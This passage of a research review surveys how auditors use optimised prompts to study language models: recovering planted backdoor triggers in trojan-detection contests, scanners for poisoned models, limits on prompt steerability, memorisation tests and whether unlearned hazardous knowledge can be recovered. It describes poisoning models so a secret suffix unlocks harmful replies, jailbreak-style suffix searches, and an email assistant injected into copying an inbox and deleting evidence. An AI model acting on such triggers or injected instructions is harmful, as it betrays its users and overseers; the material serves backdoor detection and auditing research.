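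The contest supports that conclusion for searches that start from a target string, but it didn't test every way of looking for a trigger. Maloyan also suspects that the gap between the two metrics grows with model size, because a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger. These scores could hardly show such a trend, because REASR is already close to its maximum on the smaller model, and recall is close to chance.

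### Why the search settles on the wrong trigger

Straznickas and colleagues call the strings they found unintended triggers, meaning inputs that produce a target but that nobody trained the model to respond to. Models without trojans also have such inputs, since GCG had already found some that made Vicuna produce exact target strings. Making a suspect model produce a target string therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

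The team also started GCG at the true triggers to test whether the search would stay at a correct answer if it reached one. If a trigger is a local optimum, GCG finds no single-token swap that improves the score, so the search stays there. About 33% of the true triggers were local optima in the smaller test model, compared with only 5.5% in the corresponding development model.

When GCG started from the other triggers, it found strings that made the target more probable. Fifty rounds of GCG, started at the true triggers, lowered the loss by about 30% in the test model and 70% in the development model. A stronger optimiser wouldn't solve this problem, because some wrong strings score better on the objective than the true trigger does. Even where a true trigger is a local optimum, a search that starts elsewhere may end at a different one.

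The organisers had trained the test model to resist standard optimisers such as GCG and PEZ. Straznickas and colleagues found its targets harder to force from random starting points, and think this training is the likely reason. Tuned searches still produced nearly every target. The training also meant that fewer strings near a trojan's true trigger worked better than the trigger itself, and it frustrated the team's attempts to work out what the organisers had changed inside the model.

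Entrants tried to write objectives that would favour the true triggers. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, another entrant's account, describes a penalty on tokens that also made other targets probable. The reasoning seems sound, since a planted trigger should lead only to its own target. When this entrant turned to recall, the submitted triggers already produced their targets nearly every time. Maloyan and colleagues also tried several objectives, but none isolated the planted triggers.

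Starting the search for one target at a known trigger for an unrelated target unexpectedly made it much faster, and sometimes one to three rounds were enough. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning had somehow connected the trojans inside the model, but they couldn't explain the effect. Starting this way helped them produce the targets but didn't identify the triggers, and an auditor who had no known triggers couldn't do it.

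In practice, an auditor would also lack the list of target strings and perhaps the original model. Some backdoors may be undetectable in principle, but Straznickas and colleagues note that it is probably much easier to detect that a model has been altered than to reconstruct the trigger. The contest didn't score detection.

### The 2024 contest: a behaviour in place of a target string

For a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security, Rando, Croce and colleagues trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and gave each a different secret suffix (*Competition Report*, 2024). They poisoned 25% of the training data by adding the suffix to harmful requests and labelling the harmful reply as the preferred one. Each finished model refused harmful requests without its suffix and complied with any harmful request that included it.

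Entrants knew the kind of behaviour to look for but had no target strings. The organisers supplied a reward model, trained on unpoisoned data, that gives safe replies high scores and harmful ones low scores. The task was to find, for each model *f*, a suffix *z* of 5 to 15 tokens that made the total reward over a set of questions *q<sub>i</sub>* as low as possible:

$$\min_{z} \sum_{i} r\big(q_i, f(q_i + z)\big).$$

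An entrant couldn't succeed by forcing the model to produce one prepared sentence, because the same suffix had to work on every question. The rules also forbade suffixes that contained instructions or always produced the same harmful text. A month before the deadline, the organisers told entrants that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The two best of the 12 valid entries began by comparing the embeddings of the five models, which all came from the same original, rather than with the reward model. The tokens of each model's trigger appeared unusually often in its training data, so their embeddings should have changed most. The winning team, TML, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between each pair of models. For each model, it kept only the tokens that appeared in all four of that model's lists.

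This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the other. With 50 candidates instead of 32,000, the number of possible five-token suffixes falls from about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>8</sup>. TML then ran a random search among the candidates, using the reward as the score.

Kryštof Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the second trigger, a comparison of weights made only four word fragments stand out in the embeddings. Mitka guessed the missing fragments from knowledge of English and the hint that some triggers were readable, and used the reward model only to confirm the result.

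For the model whose trigger Mitka had recovered exactly, TML submitted a suffix that shared no tokens with the true trigger. It scored better in the contest than the trigger did because it lowered the average reward further, to −7.1 rather than −5.2. TML had used gradients to find a suffix that made the model's usual refusal less likely, so the suffix may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, without using the backdoor.

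The third-placed team, Cod, relied on a genetic algorithm (which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates) and on GCG. Since the reward gives no gradient, it searched for suffixes that made sample harmful replies more probable. These are the total scores over the five models, where lower means more harmful:

| Suffixes | Total of the five average rewards |
|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |
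| TML | −33.4 |
| Mitka | −29.7 |
| Cod | −20.4 |
| No suffix | 12.0 |

On the fifth model, the planted trigger gave an average reward of −7.5. The two teams that compared embeddings reached −6.7 and −7.3, and no other team got below −1.3. Comparing embeddings found a backdoor that the other searches had largely missed, but it required related models with different triggers. Rando and colleagues say that auditors are unlikely to have such models and that future methods should not need them.

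### Writing the cause into the score

An input can produce the target behaviour for ordinary reasons. A film review that contains the word "magnificent" is probably positive, so a model that answers "positive" when it sees the word isn't responding to a backdoor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, try to exclude such words by scoring a candidate *z* for a suspected answer *t* in two parts:

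$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z).$$

*M<sub>t</sub>* is low when adding *z* to reviews of the opposite class makes the model answer *t* with high confidence. *K<sub>t</sub>* is high when *z* produces activations similar to those of genuine class-*t* reviews. The search minimises the sum of the two, so phrases score best when they change the answer without resembling ordinary evidence for it. Searching for the trigger that produces a given response is called trigger inversion.

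The search starts with single tokens, keeps the best 20, and extends them one token at a time, trying every order. Li, Yang and colleagues tested it on ten copies of Google's FLAN-T5 small, fine-tuned to label reviews as positive or negative. Five had been poisoned to answer "positive" when a review contained "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens for every poisoned model. In the three-token results reported for two of these models, the full phrase ranked first and second. The method also separated the poisoned models from the clean ones.

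The search recovered the planted cause of the behaviour, which, according to the paper, earlier trigger-inversion studies hadn't demonstrated. But the setting was unusually favourable. The auditor has to know every possible answer and have clean examples of each (50 per class in these tests). The experiments also used the model as it was before fine-tuning to exclude thousands of tokens with strong positive or negative associations. The search considered triggers of at most three tokens, the length of the planted phrase. Extending the method to models that can reply freely remains future work.

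Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gets its candidates from the model's memory. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoning examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and generates 510 outputs with different decoding settings.
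2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs, and keeps those from the largest group of similar outputs.
3. It splits the strings into short token sequences and scores each one as a possible trigger.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's replies substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor, averaged over a few ordinary prompts *p*:

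$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[ \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p) \big].$$

The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate *x* almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the next tokens become nearly certain, as they do when a trigger leads to one fixed sentence. The divergence term is low when the model's usual reply becomes improbable. None of the terms contains a target string, so the auditor doesn't have to guess one. The scanner needs the model's weights but no gradients, because it only scores sequences the model has already leaked.

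Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on backdoors modelled on earlier work from Anthropic. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. For the 12 copies of Phi-4-mini trained to repeat the fixed sentence, the reconstructed triggers matched the true ones perfectly. For the 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity was only 0.65, though the scanner still detected ten of the 12 models.

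Partial matches were often enough to set off the behaviour because the models had learned looser conditions than their trainers intended. In one very small model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. A working fragment, unlike an unrelated string from GCG, shows which part of the trigger the model responds to. However, the scanner also returned one trigger for insecure code that did not resemble the planted one but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That result was good evidence that something was wrong with the model but would have misled an auditor about the trigger.

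The scanner's assumptions are weaker than those of the contests, but in the final step the auditor still needs some idea of the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed replies and a security checker for code, and other behaviours might need different tests. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger.

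### Triggers defined by meaning

The Microsoft scanner needs a trigger that the model has memorised as text, but a trigger can also be a topic or a situation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they sampled 512 outputs without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test was limited because they didn't run the full scanner and their outputs were only 30 tokens long, but it suggests that leaked text is a poor source of candidate triggers when no fixed phrase recurs in the poisoned data.

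Their own method requires a clean model for comparison and roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations match those of the suspect on the ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing without learning the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks them by how much the activations differ:

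$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert_2,$$

where *h<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) is the activation at layer *l* at the end of the prompt.

For the Harry Potter backdoor, a related measure based on the angle between the activations scored prompts about the books roughly six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series almost three above. Neither group would trigger the behaviour, but together they point to its cause. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, the method ranked prompts related to each condition highly.

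The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers, so an auditor with a less suitable collection might see no sign of a backdoor. The output is a ranking, so someone still has to interpret it and try out possible triggers.

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to two of the models from the SaTML contest. It couldn't recover the secret suffixes, because arbitrary strings have no related topics for the ranking to pick up. But requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and threats ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had altered how the models handle harmful requests. The comparison model had undergone separate safety training, so some difference was expected, but the researchers argue that the effect was too concentrated on harmful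 requests for this training to explain it.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning. They searched for a steering vector rather than a sequence of tokens. A steering vector is a set of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. The vector had to make a given reply probable after ordinary prompts, an objective similar to that of token forcing. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label, to find out which concepts the vector contained.

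The search recovered simple behaviours planted in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One version refused to answer anything about fruit, and another responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and another, who knew only the fixed reply, worked out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic language. The replies helped somewhat because they mentioned subjects related to the triggers, but the search still found the fruit trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

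The search failed in more realistic cases. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents reporting that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. They found vectors that made the model give the warning, but the features most similar to those vectors had nothing to do with peanuts. With an unmodified model, they tried to recover "Mars" from the names of its two moons. Again they found vectors that produced the names without revealing Mars, although one simpler version of the method listed a feature for Martian minerals among unrelated features for punishment, clothing and waste.

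Thus, as the 2023 entrants had found with tokens, producing a behaviour from inside the model did not mean identifying its cause. Qin and colleagues aren't sure whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct or their methods were too weak. They hadn't tried a small token search, but they suggest finding the single input token that most increases the probability of the behaviour and checking whether it gives any clue to the trigger. They also note that an auditor could simply have asked the banana model who shouldn't eat bananas.

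## Is the behaviour the model's or the prompt's?

Geiping and colleagues used a prompt containing 256 optimised tokens to make Llama-2-7b-chat produce a random 19-digit number. Specifying one 19-digit number takes about 63 bits of information (63 yes-or-no choices). A sequence of 256 tokens, each drawn from the 25,420 that the search allowed, can carry about 3,700 bits. The prompt could therefore carry nearly sixty times the information needed to specify the number, so the output needn't reflect any disposition of the model. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 behaved similarly.

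Geiping and colleagues also tested targets other than digits, which might be a special case because safety training deals with ordinary language. They made the same model state that Dwight Schrute, a television character, was president of the United States, a claim it had corrected when a user simply asserted it. The model then added details about the country's "diameter" and its split into "Northern and Southern premiers". The optimised prompt already contained "diameter", "Split" and "northern premiers". Before drawing conclusions from what a model adds to the target, an auditor should check whether those additions also came from the prompt.

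### Can some prompt produce any behaviour?

The best-known theoretical argument that prompts can bring out almost anything comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components,

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+},$$

where *P*<sub>−</sub> behaves badly, *P*<sub>+</sub> behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem needs two further conditions. The average score of *P*<sub>−</sub> must be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. And each sentence that *P*<sub>−</sub> writes must provide, on average, more than a fixed amount β of evidence that it came from *P*<sub>−</sub> and not from *P*<sub>+</sub>. Then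 for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right) \text{ sentences}.$$

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that *P*<sub>−</sub> would write. Suppose α is *e*<sup>−20</sup>, or about 2 in a billion, and β is 10. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by roughly *e*<sup>10</sup>, or 22,000. The odds are about even after two sentences and about 22,000 to 1 after three. For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences.

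The theorem requires a component of the model that keeps misbehaving after any prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest of the model however long the text becomes. There may be no such component for an arbitrary 19-digit number. People often leave out this condition and summarise the theorem as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour of non-zero probability. Taken literally, that would cover every string, because a language model gives every string some tiny probability.

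Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume every sentence has a true score, that their guarantee covers only the next sentence, and that nobody can extract *P*<sub>−</sub> from a real model. In their experiments, they replaced it with a copy of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to be disagreeable. About three sentences from this copy were enough to change the original model's behaviour, which is close to the number the formula predicted.

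An auditor can't use the theorem to show that a model contains a behaviour, because the theorem assumes that it does (α must be greater than zero). The length of the shortest prompt also isn't a reliable measure of how common the behaviour is. Wolf and colleagues suspect that safety training lowers α but raises β, since they estimated β to be five times smaller in a model without that training. If so, training could make a behaviour rarer and still leave it easy to prompt.

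In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that for almost all settings of a GPT-style transformer's weights, however the developer trained them, every possible output has some input that produces it. The proof treats inputs as vectors of real numbers, whereas a prompt can use only the finite set of vectors that stand for tokens, so it doesn't guarantee that a prompt exists for every text. It also gives no efficient way to find the input. Jiang and Haghtalab still urge caution about judging a model's safety from its outputs alone, especially when someone has chosen inputs unlike those of normal use.

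### Which outputs can short prompts reach?

Existence theorems leave open how long the prompt must be. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured this for single-token outputs. They put up to ten tokens found by search in front of Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, then checked whether greedy decoding gave a chosen next token. They built prompts of one to three tokens greedily and used GCG for longer ones.

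In more than 97% of 5,000 cases on each of three models, the search found a prompt that made the model predict the word that really came next. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that the model itself considered most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens, it succeeded for 46% of them on Falcon-7b. The length of the successful prompts hardly depended on the target's rank, and four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

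The 46% is a lower bound, because a search can miss prompts that work. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a prompt can change the output of a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. A prompt of *k* tokens can correct the layer's output by an amount at most proportional to *k*. If the fixed text pulls the output further than that from the desired one, no prompt of that length can correct it. The proof covers only one layer, so an auditor can't use it to determine which words a complete model will never produce.

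These results show that forcing a model to output a single chosen word gives very weak evidence about the model. Ten tokens from Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 can carry 160 bits, ten times the 16 needed to specify one output token. The model's initial probability for the word is also a poor guide to whether the search will succeed. The evidence is stronger when the prompt is too short to specify the output.

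### A counting bound

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one output. If the vocabulary *V* contains |*V*| tokens, there are |*V*|<sup>*m*</sup> prompts of *m* tokens, so together they can produce at most |*V*|<sup>*m*</sup> different outputs. But there are |*V*|<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* tokens. When *n* is greater than *m*, the share of these strings that an *m*-token prompt can produce is therefore

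$$\text{share} \le \frac{|V|^m}{|V|^n} = |V|^{m-n}.$$

With five-token prompts, eight-token outputs and a vocabulary of 32,000, the share of possible outputs that some prompt can produce is at most 32,000<sup>−3</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>14</sup>. This bound holds for any model weights and any fixed system prompt. If the model samples its replies and the auditor requires the output to appear with probability at least *p*, each prompt has at most 1/*p* such outputs, so the bound is multiplied by 1/*p*.

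Suppose an auditor chooses a long string without looking at the model, and a much shorter prompt makes the model produce it. The prompt can't have specified the whole string, and luck isn't a credible explanation, so the model must have supplied part of it.

The model's contribution may still be uninteresting. The bound treats all strings as equally likely choices, but auditors mostly test text that people wrote, and much of that is predictable. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a chat model to count from 1 to 1,000. The output is far longer than the request, but producing it requires only the ability to count.

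The bound can take predictability into account. Let *q* be another language model that has never processed the text in question, and suppose that the text is a typical sample from *q*. If *q* gives a string *y* a probability of 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, then *y* contains *b* bits of surprise. At most |*V*|<sup>*m*</sup> strings have an *m*-token prompt, so

$$\Pr\big[\,y \text{ has an } m\text{-token prompt and at least } b \text{ bits of surprise}\,\big] \le |V|^m \, 2^{-b}.$$

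Five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 75 bits. A 30-token sentence with four bits of surprise per token has 120 bits, and the chance that a five-token prompt produces such a sentence is at most about 1 in 40 trillion. With two bits per token, the sentence has only 60 bits, so the bound excludes nothing, even though the prompt is a sixth as long as the sentence.

Real searches seem to be much less efficient than the bound allows. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that controlling one bit of a model's output took between about 16 and 25 bits of control over its input. This range held across a hundredfold difference in model size, and the figure was similar whether the attacker changed tokens or internal activations. At that rate, the 63 bits of the 19-digit number would need 70 to 110 of Geiping and colleagues' permitted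 tokens, so 256 were ample. A prompt shorter than its output is therefore even less like ordinary steering than the counting bound suggests.

### Measuring memorisation by the shortest prompt

Schwarzschild and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test of whether a model has memorised a passage from its training data. Earlier tests had opposite weaknesses. One gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word, which a developer can defeat by training the model to avoid exact repetition. Another counts a passage as memorised if any prompt produces it, which would include a prompt that contains the passage and an instruction to repeat it. The proposed measure, the adversarial compression ratio, is

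$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt that produces } y}.$$

If a five-token prompt produces a 25-token quotation, the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a passage as memorised when this ratio exceeds 1.

Nobody can check every prompt, so the test uses GCG to search for a short one that makes the model produce the passage. The first search starts with five random tokens and runs for up to 200 steps. If it succeeds, the next search uses one token fewer. If it fails, the next uses five more tokens and 20% more steps. The shortest prompt found may not be the shortest that exists, so the measured ratio of passage length to prompt length can be too low but not too high.

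They tested the method on four kinds of text, using Pythia models, whose training data is public. Two kinds were controls: 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, and sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for either control. But by this measure, Pythia-1.4B had memorised some Wikipedia sentences from its training data and almost half of a set of famous quotations. Replacing GCG with a random search gave slightly longer prompts but the same pattern, so the difference between the kinds of text wasn't specific to GCG.

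GCG couldn't compress the random strings, so it wasn't simply packing arbitrary text into fewer tokens. It couldn't compress the news sentences either, so the model's ability to write ordinary English wasn't enough. Neither control rules out the possibility that a passage compresses because it is unusually predictable, such as a standard legal notice that the model could complete from hundreds of similar ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues say the threshold can vary with the passage, and could depend on how well an ordinary compression program, or a language model that never trained on the passage, compresses it. An auditor could also compare each suspect passage with an equally predictable one that the model hasn't seen.

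The measure is useful when a developer has hidden a memorised text without removing it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found two tokens that, when added to a request for a famous quotation, made Llama-2-7B-chat give a particular 16-word quotation. When they added a system prompt forbidding famous quotations, the model refused, but a new search found a few tokens that produced the same quotation. One of the first two tokens was a fragment of the quotation's opening word, so the prompt gave the model a cue. But two tokens can't specify 16 words, and the instruction to give a quotation didn't favour any particular one.

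### Has the model forgotten, or is it only refusing?

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. An auditor then wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to reach. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) searched for a single prefix to put before every question, because a separate prompt for each question could contain the answer.

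Their test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, each with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. They started from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and tested two versions altered by the unlearning methods RMU and NPO, and a third that had only been trained to refuse. For each version, they optimised a prefix on six questions that the original model answered correctly and the altered one didn't. They used a modified form of Thompson and Sklar's optimiser that also kept the altered model's internal activations close to the original's.

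| Version of the model | Accuracy without the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | – |
| Unlearned with RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

The argument is that a prefix chosen using six questions can't contain the answers to more than a thousand others, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. Other researchers had reported that GCG didn't work against RMU.

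*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) disputes the argument with a calculation. Specifying the right answer to a four-choice question takes two bits, so doing this for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits. The prefix had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, so it could carry about 1,500 bits, which is in principle enough to encode the answers.

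That they would fit doesn't make it likely that they were there. The search used only six questions, so it had no direct source for the other answers. The model would also have had to decode them, and at Fort's rate 1,500 bits of input control only 60 to 94 bits of output, or 30 to 47 answers. (Fort measured control over a continuation, not over answers to many separate questions, so the comparison is rough.)

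A more serious possibility is that the prefix carries a rule that improves many guesses at once. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) had already found this in prompts optimised to extract facts. BERT got 31.1% of a set of test facts right with handwritten prompts and 42.2% with prompts found by AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt had searched for those prompts using other facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces. These facts helped to predict the test facts, though researchers had assumed they wouldn't. A simple word-counting classifier trained on them, with no language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It could use the fact that French was the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages, or that the name "BMW M Coupe" includes the maker's.

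Zhong and colleagues then ran the searches on versions of BERT that couldn't have stored any facts, because either all their weights or just their embeddings were random. The optimised prompts still produced some correct answers. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) concluded that it remained unclear whether optimised prompts improve recall or leak new knowledge into the model.

Feng and colleagues tried to demonstrate such a leak. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, optimised a prefix on that copy using seven questions, and gave the prefix to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret the gain as knowledge injected by the prefix. But seven questions give a prefix little opportunity to pick up hundreds of answers, and it may simply have helped a small model to use what it already knew,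 or to handle the format. Whichever explanation is right, the prefix added 14 points to a model from which no knowledge had been removed, so some of the 24 points gained by the RMU model may have the same cause. Łucki and colleagues don't report their original model's accuracy with a prefix, which would have helped to test this.

The format of the answers matters as well. Łucki and colleagues took the most probable letter (A, B, C or D) as the model's answer. When Feng and colleagues checked the answers that the RMU model wrote out in full, its accuracy with the prefix was only 26.3%, compared with 53.9% for letters. Łucki and colleagues had already noticed that the highest-scoring prefixes didn't necessarily restore the model's ability to hold a conversation, and that those that did often led to confident wrong answers.

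Other evidence besides the prefix indicates that the RMU model retained its knowledge. Łucki and colleagues restored its accuracy to 64.7% by removing certain directions from its activations, with no optimised prompt. Fine-tuning on ten examples that excluded the hazardous material raised its accuracy to 61.6%. Together with these results, the prefix supports the conclusion that RMU hid the knowledge instead of erasing it, though the prefix alone would leave room for doubt.

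Prompt length is another check. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of the answers. After 16 steps of unlearning, it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share. They also tested a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and short prompts could still produce nearly as much of the text as before. A separate search on the same model targeted only a generic agreeing opening, so its objective contained no information about the answers. It obtained 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the altered one.

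But this measure also depends on the format. Feng and colleagues applied it to the biology questions in three ways. Unlearning seemed to have done little when the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, but it seemed to have worked well when the right letter had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate and NPO increased it. They recommend treating a memorised passage as strong evidence that the information is present, and the absence of one as inconclusive.

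### Controls for what the prompt supplies

Each of these disputes lacks a comparison that would help settle it. An auditor needs to know how well the same search would have done if the model had lacked the behaviour. The several ways to find out differ mainly in the resources they require.

The simplest check is to repeat the search with irrelevant targets. An auditor who suspects that a model has leaked a private document can write passages of the same length and style that can't have been in its training data, then search for prompts that produce them. Both sets must have the same search budget and the same limit on prompt length. If the search produces 60 of 100 suspect passages and 58 of 100 invented ones, the 60 successes are no evidence of a leak. If the invented passages need prompts ten times as long, the successes are evidence of one. The same comparison works for other fixed outputs.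 If a dealership's chatbot has any real inclination to promise refunds, it should be easier to find a prompt that makes it promise one than a prompt that produces an equally long promise no dealership would make.

If a behaviour may have entered during fine-tuning, the auditor can run separate searches on the model and its earlier version. This is fairer than running one found prompt on both, because the search fitted that prompt to one model and it may fail on the other for that reason alone. If both searches succeed equally well, the auditor has no reason to attribute the behaviour to fine-tuning. The same applies to planted triggers. In an audit of unlearning, the auditor can also give the prefix to the earlier version to measure how much it improves accuracy when no knowledge has been removed.

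The most informative comparison is with a model trained the same way but without the relevant data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this the gold standard for unlearning but notes that retraining a modern language model from scratch costs too much, so researchers use substitutes. One is to add the knowledge artificially and compare the model with a copy that wasn't given it. Phi-1.5 came out before anyone invented the 200 fictional authors, so a copy without the extra training can't know about them. For a behaviour that comes from fine-tuning, repeating only the fine-tuning without the relevant data may be affordable.

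A model with random weights can also serve as a control, but an imperfect one. Zhong and colleagues point out that optimising a prompt for one is harder, so the test may underestimate how much a prompt can contribute to a trained model's answers. They suggest instead sorting the test questions into easy ones, which a control model also answers correctly, and the rest, where success is better evidence of knowledge.

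Keeping some questions out of the search is necessary but doesn't replace these comparisons. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors and found that it improved on questions it hadn't trained on. Because the invented authors were unrelated, Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularities in how the questions were written. They also propose that every audit state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the prompt may carry. A limit in bits is crude, as their calculation illustrates, but it would at least distinguish a result that took a two-token prompt from one that took 256 tokens.

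### Is steerability itself a defect?

One reply is that the source of the behaviour doesn't matter. If an outsider can make a model do something harmful, the developer has a problem whether or not the model was inclined to do it. Łucki and colleagues apply a version of this standard to unlearning, which they count as a failure if any method can recover substantial accuracy without teaching the model the answers.

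Geiping and colleagues argue that forced outputs matter for models that act on someone's behalf. When a chatbot only returns text to the person who wrote the prompt, the worst outcome is usually that this person gets something they shouldn't have. But if an assistant reads and answers email, a stranger could send a message that makes it copy the whole inbox into a reply and then delete the evidence, which harms the inbox's owner rather than the person who wrote the prompt. The number test is alarming for such a system because the number was arbitrary, and the same method might force a command instead.

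The reply is sound for security, but it changes what the auditor should report. Finding that an outsider's text can dictate the model's output is evidence of outside control, and it doesn't show that the model is biased, dishonest or hiding a secret. Since nearly every model may be steerable to some degree, the auditor also has to report how much control an outsider gets and how much effort it takes.

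Bhargava and colleagues measure how far prompts can steer a model. They call a model *k*-ε controllable on a set of passages and target outputs if prompts of at most *k* tokens can produce at least a fraction 1 − ε of the targets. By that definition, Falcon-7b is controllable with *k* = 10 and ε = 0.54 on targets drawn evenly from its ranking. Fort instead measures the number of input bits needed to control each output bit. This number varied little between small and large models, which suggests that steerability is a general property of language models that developers can't expect to remove by making models larger. The danger then depends largely on the surrounding system, including how many tokens a stranger can insert, whether a filter removes gibberish, and what the software does with the model's output.

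## Does an unreadable prompt say anything about ordinary use?

A search that scores prompts only by their effect on the model usually returns gibberish, because readable text makes up a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences. If a fluent writer could choose among 50 sensible tokens at each step, there would be about 10<sup>34</sup> readable prompts of 20 tokens, out of 10<sup>90</sup> in all. The rest mix word fragments, code, punctuation and foreign scripts, and GCG's usual objective doesn't penalise them.

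The search may favour rare tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared prompts found by search with the training data of two models and saw that these prompts rely on rarer tokens than ordinary prompts do. They suggest that models learn less about rare tokens, and that these tokens may therefore affect the score more strongly.

When a gibberish prompt produces a bad reply, the reply may be an artefact of how the model processes inputs that no user would send. In that case it is poor evidence about ordinary use. But the tokens may instead carry a compressed meaning that the model also responds to in plain text, so a user who expressed that meaning could get the same reply.

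### Gibberish that works like an ordinary prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for gibberish with the same effect as a readable prompt. They sampled replies *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* to a readable prompt *x*\* and looked for the prompt *x* that minimises

$$d(x^* \| x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \log p(y_i \mid x^*) - \log p(y_i \mid x) \big].$$

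This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both prompts give every reply the same probability. The search ran on Vicuna for 100 instructions, with 100 replies to each. For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the replies and asked to guess the instruction.

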